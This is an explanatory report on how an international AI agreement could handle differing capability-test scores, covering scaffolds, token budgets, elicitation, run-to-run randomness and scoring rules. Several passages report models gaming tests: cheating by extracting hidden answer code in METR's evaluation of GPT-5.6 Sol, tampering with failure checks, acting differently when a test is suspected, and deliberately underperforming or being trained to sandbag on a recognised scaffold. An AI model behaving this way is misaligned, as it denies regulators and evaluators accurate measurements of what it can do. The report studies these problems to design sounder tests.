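# Tolerances, retests and dispute settlement when parties to an AI agreement get different evaluation scores

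## What a threshold test is and why two parties can get different scores

A threshold test is a test of an AI model whose score decides whether a legal duty applies. For example, an international agreement on AI might require a developer to report and secure any model that solves at least 60% of a given set of hacking tasks. The threshold in this case is 60%.

Two competent testers will rarely get the same score for the same model. Suppose the host party, the state whose developer made the model, gets 57%, while the inspectorate, an international body that tests models on behalf of all parties, gets 62%. If the agreement's threshold lies between these scores, only one of them puts the developer under a duty, though neither side need have cheated or made a mistake. The agreement therefore needs a tolerance, meaning the largest difference between two scores that the parties will treat as ordinary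 variation. It also needs rules on who retests the model when the difference is larger, and who decides if the retest doesn't settle the dispute.

### From a task to a score

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from an international network of government AI institutes, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, using tools such as a web browser or code executor and making decisions in a loop. An automated evaluation of such an agent goes roughly as follows.

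Testers give the model a set of tasks with checkable outcomes, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to read a protected file. The model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The scaffold, which some testers call a harness, is software that runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back as new input and keeps a record of earlier steps. It repeats this until the model stops or uses up its computing budget. All of this happens in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps the commands from affecting anything outside. The computing budget limits how much text the model may produce on a task, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets.

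A grader then marks each attempt. If a rule can check the answer, a short program compares a file or string with the correct one. Otherwise, testers often have a second large language model (LLM) grade the attempt using a written marking scheme, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

One attempt at one task is a trial, and one complete pass through the task set is a run. A run's score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, but testers can count solved tasks in more than one way. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts at a task. If testers average over attempts, the task adds 0.5 to the total. If they allow five attempts and give full credit when any one of them succeeds (a convention called pass@5), the chance of credit is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, provided the attempts are independent. A clause that refers only to "solving 60% of the tasks" could mean either. NAAIMES calls for evaluators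 to document the metric and the aggregation method, and a treaty would have to specify both.

### When an AI system runs the test

An evaluating agent is an AI system that sets up, runs or grades the test of another model. NAAIMES already treats parts of this as normal practice, and evaluators may use a language model to improve prompts, judge answers and scan transcripts for cheating. For judging and scanning, the guidance is to check the model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

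When an AI agent runs the whole evaluation, it adds some randomness of its own. Two sites (a site is one organisation testing on its own computers, with its own staff or evaluating agents) can therefore start with identical instructions and end up with different prompts and tool settings. The parties then have to specify the version of the evaluating agent as well as the version of the tested model. The agent's grading errors also tend to repeat. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of unfinished answer, it will probably do so in run after run, and extra runs will not average the error away. An inspectorate would also have reason to be wary if the host party's evaluating agent came from the same developer as the tested model.

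Elicitation is work on prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. An evaluating agent's speed lets it try far more variants than a human team. If it tries them on the same tasks that later produce the official score, it may fit the set-up to those tasks and inflate the result. NAAIMES ranks this among the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and hold back 20–30%, unseen, for the final score. On a set of 500 tasks, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, so a treaty test would do better with a separate supply of tasks for tuning.

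### Where the differences come from

A gap between two sites' scores can start almost anywhere in this chain. The model's words are picked partly at random, and some randomness remains even at settings meant to remove it, because of how providers batch requests. The sites may hold different versions of the model, or one may run the same version with its internal numbers stored less precisely or with less room for long inputs. One site may have switched off the model's safeguards while the other tests a version that refuses some of the tasks. The sites may also differ in their prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets, number of attempts and rules for adding up results. One copy of the task set may lack an update or contain a task that no longer works. Graders disagree, and people make configuration mistakes. At one site the model may have found answers online or tampered with the check meant to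 catch failure. It may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Parties disputing a score can confuse three questions that each need a different kind of proof: what score a site obtained, what the model can do, and whether an obligation applies.

If a site keeps full records, another party can use them to recount its score. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, the logs of any LLM judge, and a note of the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

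Evaluators infer what a model can do from its score. NAAIMES calls the ability that an evaluation is supposed to capture the "measurement construct", and evaluators have to argue that their tasks capture it. A score may be low because the prompts were poor, or high because the model came across solution files left in the sandbox. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. He still thinks some evaluation findings are very meaningful.

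Whether an obligation applies depends on the treaty's wording. The parties could agree that it starts when the inspectorate's score reaches 60%, when both scores do, or when either does. If only the inspectorate's score counts, the host party's score of 57% has no legal effect, even if the host tested carefully.

A host government might argue, "We measured 57%, so the model is not dangerous, so we owe nothing." Its logs support only the first of these claims. The inspectorate can make the same mistake. If it replies that the model would solve more tasks with better tools, it may well be right about the model's abilities and still have no valid score over the threshold.

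### The reference case and the two errors

An invented example, called the reference case here, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. None of its numbers comes from a real test or treaty.

| Feature of the reference case | In percentage points | In tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task set | 100 | 500 |
| Threshold | 60 | 300 |
| Host party's score, average of nine runs | 57.0 | 285 |
| Inspectorate's score, average of nine runs | 62.0 | 310 |
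| Run-to-run variation (standard deviation when one site repeats the test) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Between-site variation (standard deviation of the extra spread between sites) | 2.0 | 10 |

The two sites' scores differ by 25 tasks. Their average is 59.5%, which is two or three tasks short of the threshold, so settling on the average would not make the outcome much less arbitrary.

A model's long-run score is the average that a very large number of runs at a very large number of competent sites would give under the agreed procedure. Nobody can observe it directly, but it provides a standard for judging whether relying on a site's result would lead to a wrong decision. The parties' decision can be wrong in two ways. It triggers an obligation without cause if it imposes the obligation when the long-run score is below the threshold. It lets the developer escape an obligation if it doesn't impose one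 when the long-run score is at or above the threshold. If the long-run score in the reference case is 59%, relying on the inspectorate's 62% triggers the obligation without cause. If it is 61%, relying on the host party's 57% lets the developer escape the obligation.

Both definitions take the agreed test as given. If the test poorly measures what the model can do, the parties can decide every case correctly and still regulate the wrong models. Tolerance rules can't fix this, so the parties have to address it when they choose the test.

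When an obligation is triggered without cause, the developer and its host state face delay, security spending and perhaps falling behind rivals, while the other parties bear most of the risk if a developer escapes an obligation that should apply. The two sides therefore have opposite preferences about the decision rule, even if both are honest about their measurements.

In the reference case, the chance of a wrong result depends heavily on the rule for combining the two sites' scores. The average of nine runs at one site has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points around the long-run score (the square root of 2.0² + 1.5²/9). Suppose the long-run score is 59%, one point under the threshold, and that errors are normally distributed. Each site then has about a 31% chance of reporting 60% or more. The duty is wrongly triggered about 53% of the time if one score over the threshold is enough,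 and about 10% of the time if both must be over. For a model with a long-run score of 61%, the duty is wrongly missed about 10% of the time under the "either score" rule and about 53% under the "both scores" rule. Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so parties need better measurement to reduce both.

### How things stood in late 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the closest thing to an international body for this kind of measurement. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American standards agency NIST, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), credits its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network. It has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United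 Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The network took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American center has since changed its name too, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

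The members have moved from general principles towards detailed advice. After meeting in San Diego, they agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, that results need estimates of uncertainty, and that testers should aim for best-case or realistic performance depending on their purpose, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The *Best Practice* document followed in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The members also test models jointly. None of this is binding. The guidance is written for third-party evaluators and doesn't cover agentic evaluations or the interpretation of results, both of which a treaty threshold would depend on. NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)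 makes agentic capabilities a priority for the next round of work.

Outside evaluators mostly work on terms that the companies set. NPR found no common standards for how evaluators deal with developers or what their reports must contain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An inspectorate with as little time as SecureBio would be comparing its rushed score with one from a developer that had access to the model throughout.

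Treaties have been proposed, but as far as public reports up to the start of December 2026 show, no governments have concluded an agreement that ties an obligation to a capability score. The closest text appears to be the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine company chiefs signed on 9 November. The signatories, among them France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic and OpenAI, commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. They name NAAIMES as a body that can help make results comparable. The declaration contains no threshold and no procedure for conflicting results. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, as BetaKit's *Government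 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out.

Separately, the United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building with no means of enforcement or verification. Sharing best practices for testing advanced models was one aim for the November talks in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That might eventually help two rival sites get closer scores, but it is far from a shared threshold.

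Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits tied to common measures. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This is one company's proposal to its competitors, and it places no obligation on any state.

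A drafter also cannot avoid the measurement problem by using a word in place of a number. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that an American executive order of September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covers. A clause that attached duties to "super intelligence" in that sense would apply to every AI system.

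## Choosing between a fixed protocol and the best obtainable performance

Before setting a tolerance, the parties must decide what kind of performance the score should measure. They could write a reference protocol, a test procedure fixed in advance that every site must follow, and accept whatever score the model gets under it. Or they could require full elicitation, in which each site gets the best performance it can out of the model.

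In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES leaves this choice to evaluators. It advises them to mark outputs by the same criteria every time, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Treaty drafters want both a number that two governments can compare and a warning when a model becomes dangerous, so this advice doesn't settle the choice for them.

### One model, two harnesses

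ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model's score reflects how efficiently it plays compared with people.

In September 2026 the foundation published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on the same day. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces the older part of a long record with a summary, which is called compaction.

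| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If this had been a treaty test with a 60% threshold, Astra would have far exceeded it with the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, it would have exceeded the threshold only at maximum effort and fallen just short one step down. That small difference may be noise, since ARC Prize uses a single run. The 36-point gap between the two setups at the same effort level is much harder to attribute to chance. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, because every Provider Adapter result cost less than any Standard result.

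OpenAI had already described the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

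ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, and thinks a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings customers get. For a treaty about dangerous abilities, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because someone who misused Astra would get retained reasoning and compaction as ordinary product features, without any special skill. A legal test that leaves out these features measures a weaker system than the one on sale.

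That argument doesn't extend to every harness. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness presumably put their own understanding of the familiar game into it. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

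Comparisons across harnesses can also mislead people who have no stake in the outcome. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness.

### How scores rise with the token budget

Two sites using an identical scaffold can still differ in how much text they let the model read and produce, which testers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models unusually large token budgets for hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget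 was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling would add around 5.4 points on average. If the reference case behaved the same way, a site that allowed twice as many tokens as the other would score about five points higher, which alone could account for the gap between the host party's 57% and the inspectorate's 62%.

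The effect is also large when testers measure a model by the length of task it can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, this length rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

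The effect of a larger budget varies by test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks under closely similar procedures, comparing usual budgets with much larger ones. The average gain was 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 11.9 on the wide-ranging Humanity's Last Exam, though the FrontierMath result is based on just twelve problems. The gain was only 0.3 points on both the medical test HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual budget is already large. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The choice of budget would therefore matter most for a treaty threshold on hacking.

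### The case for a reference protocol

The best argument for a fixed procedure is that it makes disputes decidable. If both sites had to use the same scaffold, settings and budget, an outsider can check from their logs whether they did. If they did, the remaining difference in scores comes from variation that the parties can measure and allow for. With full elicitation, the other party can always claim that a low-scoring site should have tried harder, and the site can't use its logs to disprove this.

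A fixed procedure also lets a developer estimate the cost of compliance and run the test before the inspectorate does. It makes this year's models comparable with last year's, too. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI has limited some of its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens to allow this comparison, while acknowledging that the limit reduces the models' success.

The main objection to stopping a test early is that it can miss the ability that prompted the treaty. Drafters could lower the threshold to compensate, for example from 60% to 48% if models usually gain 12 points from a proper budget. Because the gain varies between models, this uniform discount would catch some models that pose less danger than the parties intended and miss others that pose more. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0 between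 models, and they find that newer models generally make better use of large budgets.

A common scaffold may also suit some models better than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, found that switching scaffolds on one coding test shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. In a study at KTH in Stockholm, the model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. If an American or Chinese agency designed the treaty scaffold around its own country's models, the other country could reasonably object that the test was not the same for both.

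Finally, a developer can train its model for a fixed test. The usual worry is that the model will be trained to do well on known tasks, but a developer that wants to escape a treaty duty might train it to do badly when it recognises the official scaffold or prompt. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. Secret tasks help against ordinary overfitting, but they would not stop a model from recognising a scaffold whose code every party holds. The parties would need to compare the model's scores under the official scaffold with its scores under other set-ups.

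### The case for full elicitation

A threshold exists because of what someone might do with the model, and that person will not keep to the treaty's token limit. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. By that measure, a careless test gives the model a score closer to that of a much smaller model.

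AISI matches its elicitation to the people it is worried about, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Treaty drafters could do the same. If they fear a criminal group with a rented model, the relevant score is what the group could get with public tools and a modest budget. They need to assume expert staff and a great deal of computing power if they fear a government that has stolen the model.

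A fixed token budget also becomes less adequate over time. Among models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a treaty kept the smaller budget for several years, its tests would understate progress, and its duties would begin later and later relative to the danger.

Cost is a fairly weak objection. AISI paid about $10 on average for each attempt at its 50-million-token limit. At that price, nine runs of 500 tasks would cost a site $45,000, which is little for a government. Longer tasks and more expensive models would raise the bill, but probably not enough that it should decide the matter.

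The serious problem is that elicitation has no natural end. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on a single kind of software-rebuilding task and made progress that earlier models could not. Each further doubling of tokens may add a few more points, so the party willing to pay for it can usually produce the higher score. A clean high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score may only mean that the tester ran short of money, time or ideas. If the agreement lets any party elicit without limit, the final score for legal purposes will in practice be the one obtained by whoever spends most.

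Differences in evaluators' skill also widen the gap between scores. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Two honest expert teams could therefore get scores that differ by far more than the run-to-run variation, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

### How the scoring rule can decide the result

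Parties that agree on the scaffold and the budget still have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, faced this question in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. How to treat these attempts made an enormous difference:

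| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding a flaw in the test. In a treaty on hacking, that might itself be evidence of a dangerous skill, but it is different from solving the tasks the parties agreed on.

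The same thing can happen with an ordinary percentage. Suppose that in one run of the reference case the model solves 285 tasks honestly, cheats on 25 and fails the other 190. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 57%. If it counts as success, the score is 62%. If the site removes the 25 tasks, the model has solved 285 out of 475, or exactly 60%, which meets the threshold. The two parties could therefore report the scores they disagree about in the reference case even if their logs were identical.

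For the legal score, counting cheating as failure is the most defensible default, because the score then still measures the share of tasks the model solved within the rules. But if cheating affects more than an agreed share of attempts, say 2%, the protocol should require the parties to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, which is another reason to fix both in advance.

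### Who gains from which method

Developers normally want high scores. OpenAI, for example, put the 99.9% result in its launch announcement for Astra. But when a high score brings reporting duties, security costs or delay, the developer and its host party benefit from weak elicitation. They may prefer a small budget, a plain scaffold and active safeguards, and they can defend each as prudent or realistic. A rival state benefits from strong elicitation, because the resulting duties would slow the other side's developer, and it can defend its large budgets as realistic too.

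Without lying, each side can stop tuning once it has a score that suits it. The host party can stop at 57%, and the rival can carry on until it gets past 60%.

The host party also has better information. OpenAI knew how its models normally handle memory and found the two settings that tripled Sol's score. When METR tested Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning and a set-up guide for outside assessors. An inspectorate would need the same kind of help, but the developer would have a reason to withhold it.

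The developer's commercial interest in high scores can partly correct for this. A treaty could require every developer to hand over the full configuration behind any score it publishes or shows to customers. If a company advertises 80% on a test and then reports 57% to the inspectorate, the parties can rerun the advertised configuration. A developer could respond by publishing fewer scores, though it would lose some marketing.

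States that host several leading developers, such as the United States and China, will be the host party in some cases and the rival in others. These mixed interests give them a reason to accept a moderate rule. A state without such developers bears little of the burden of a duty and would probably favour strong elicitation every time.

### Compromises

One compromise is to fix the protocol but allow a capped amount of elicitation. The protocol sets the scaffold, default prompt and token budget for each attempt, and each site may then use a set amount of compute to improve the prompt and tools. The cap should apply to compute rather than staff time because an evaluating agent can try hundreds of variants in a day.

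If each site keeps its own improvements, however, the two will end up running different tests. They could avoid this by exchanging configurations, trying both on practice tasks, and using whichever does better for the official runs at both sites. The official scores would then remain comparable, and if the host party submitted a weaker configuration than the inspectorate's, it would gain nothing because both sites would use the stronger one. The host party could still withhold a setting that nobody else knows about, so the developer should also have to declare the settings it uses in its own products.

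This only works if the practice tasks come from a separate pool, so that the sites see none of the 500 scoring tasks while tuning. Besides the tuning and scoring sets, NAAIMES recommends a third set of two to five items for a first look at how the model behaves. It also recommends that evaluators write down their plan before they receive the model, then record each change they try, their reason for it and its effect on the score.

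Each site should deposit its final configuration with the inspectorate before anyone opens the scoring tasks. Two existing programmes offer partial precedents for keeping such tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American government programme that scores models on blind test data. ARC Prize also keeps some tasks private and requires companies not to retain any data from them, but it concedes that some tasks may leak over time because it has to send them to the companies' servers. A treaty test would face the same problem whenever the developer hosts the model.

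The other main compromise is to take the legal score only from the fixed protocol and to treat elicitation results as grounds for review. Suppose both sites get 52% under the protocol, but a third government reports 68% with its own scaffold and a budget ten times larger. That report doesn't trigger the duty. Instead, the inspectorate obtains the government's configuration and tries it on fresh tasks to see whether the protocol is missing something important. If it is, the parties can revise the protocol.

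Critics could object that a review without consequences lets a dangerous model escape the duty on a technicality, or that a review with the power to impose the duty in effect brings back full elicitation. A reasonable compromise is to give the review consequences but limit what can trigger it. The challenger would have to disclose its configuration and costs, stay below a spending limit based on the kind of attacker the treaty addresses, and get its result on tasks it had not used for tuning. Each model version might face only one such review unless new evidence appears.

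A treaty would probably do best to use both compromises. The protocol should include the developer's normal product features, a generous token budget and one capped round of tuning, so that the legal score already includes most of the easily available performance. Reviews would then deal with the exceptions. If the protocol gets much less out of a model than customers can at home, almost every case will end in a review instead of being settled by the fixed score.

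Someone must still choose the token budget. AISI describes Irregular's proposal to use the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is an economical choice. It suits a threshold aimed at criminals who care about money, but not one aimed at a state that would pay far more for a single success.

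Drafters could adapt a different criterion from McFadyen and colleagues, who call the remaining growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling before the cap. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the second half of the budget can add only about 0.3 points. In the reference case, that is one or two of the 500 tasks in each run, which the sites can count from their logs. The hacking tasks failed this criterion for every model even at 50 million tokens, so the treaty would still need an upper limit.

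### What the protocol must pin down

A clause such as "run the agreed benchmark" is too vague. The protocol needs to specify each of the following, with exact version numbers where they exist.

| Item | What the parties should specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, who runs it, its numerical precision and how much text it can take in at once | Epoch AI found that the same open model scored differently with different hosting companies |
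| Safeguards | On or off | A refusal otherwise looks like a lack of ability |
| Scaffold version | The exact code, the prompts, the tools and what the model can remember | Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9% with two harnesses |
| Reasoning effort | One setting, or the best of several named settings | One step moved Astra from 62.7% to 59.3% |
| Token and time budgets | The limits for each attempt, and whether input and hidden reasoning count towards them | Hacking scores keep rising with the budget |
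| Attempts and feedback | How often the model may answer, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong | On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without |
| Grader | The program or judging model, its version and its marking scheme | Two graders may disagree about the same answer |
| Aggregation rule | How attempts become a task score and tasks become a percentage | An average and a best-of-five rule give different totals |
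| Cheating | The definition, who applies it and how it affects the score | METR's estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Errors and missing tasks | When to repeat an attempt, and which tasks remain in the total | Dropping tasks can raise or lower a percentage |

The last row can decide a case. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in a well-known coding benchmark because of infrastructure problems. If the host party in the reference case solved 285 tasks and left out 23 broken ones that it would have failed, its score would rise from 57.0% to 59.7%.

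Prompts deserve as much care as software versions, since a difference in prompting separated some institutes' scores in the network's 2024 pilot test.

Whether to test with safeguards on or off depends on which threat the parties want to measure. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from the product, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what could be done by a thief with a copy of the model or a skilled user who gets round the protections. Since AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, a threshold for dangerous abilities should normally use the score with safeguards off. The parties could also run the test with safeguards on, but they should say in advance that its score has no effect on the duty.

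Budgets in tokens are safer than budgets in money. ARC Prize states a limit of $10,000 per test run, yet each Astra result it published cost more than $17,000. A nonprofit can make an exception for an important model, but if a treaty body did so, the host party would have good grounds to contest the result.

The protocol will also need replacing. AISI found that two recent models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Once that happens, the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The parties should therefore number each edition of the protocol and apply the one in force when the developer submits its model. Otherwise, a party that dislikes a result could push for a new edition while the case is open.

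## Measuring how much one site's score changes on repetition

A site that runs the test twice will usually get two different scores, even if it follows the protocol exactly. Metrologists study this variation as repeatability, and in the reference case its standard deviation is 1.5 points. The parties need to measure the variation before they can tell whether a gap between two sites' scores is larger than chance would produce.

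### Why the same test gives different scores

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and software then draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

Runs can still differ at temperature zero, because computers round as they add, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4 and 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4). Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The probabilities for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly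 tied, this can change which one is more probable.

The lab, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Evaluators still often assume that outputs at temperature zero are reproducible, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

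A small difference in wording hardly matters in a short answer, but an agent takes everything it has written so far as input for its next step. One changed word can therefore lead to a different command and eventually a different outcome.

### The KTH study

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much the score on a whole test changes when the test is repeated. The KTH researchers used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automated tests that check each solution. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and zero. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations produced 60,000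 trajectories, each the complete record of one attempt at a problem.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
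| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, the same as in the reference case. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation and sometimes increased it.

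Runs of the same task also diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was the 5th at the recommended temperature and the 56th at zero. At temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a problem in Django, a software library for websites, matched for 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The other continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

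The study covers one coding benchmark and fairly small models, in scaffolds that keep the full history of each attempt. A treaty test of hacking would probably use longer tasks and scaffolds that summarise old steps, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more. On one business-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a single model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the testers reset the environment to the same state each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

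The parties should therefore estimate the standard deviation by repeating the treaty test itself on more than one model. If nine runs of one model give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.9. Nine runs of each of 12 models would narrow that range to about 1.3 to 1.7, provided the models' scores vary by similar amounts between runs.

### What belongs to the runs and what belongs to the tasks

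The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 60% score on 500 tasks, this gives √(0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. That is more than the 1.5 points a site sees when it repeats the test, because the formula treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. It therefore includes luck in which tasks were chosen as well as in how the model did on them.

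To separate the two, let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves task i in one attempt, and assume that attempts at different tasks are independent. The variances are then:

- from repeating the same tasks: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by 500
- from the choice of tasks: the variance of pᵢ across tasks, divided by 500
- in total: p(1 − p)/500, where p is the average of pᵢ

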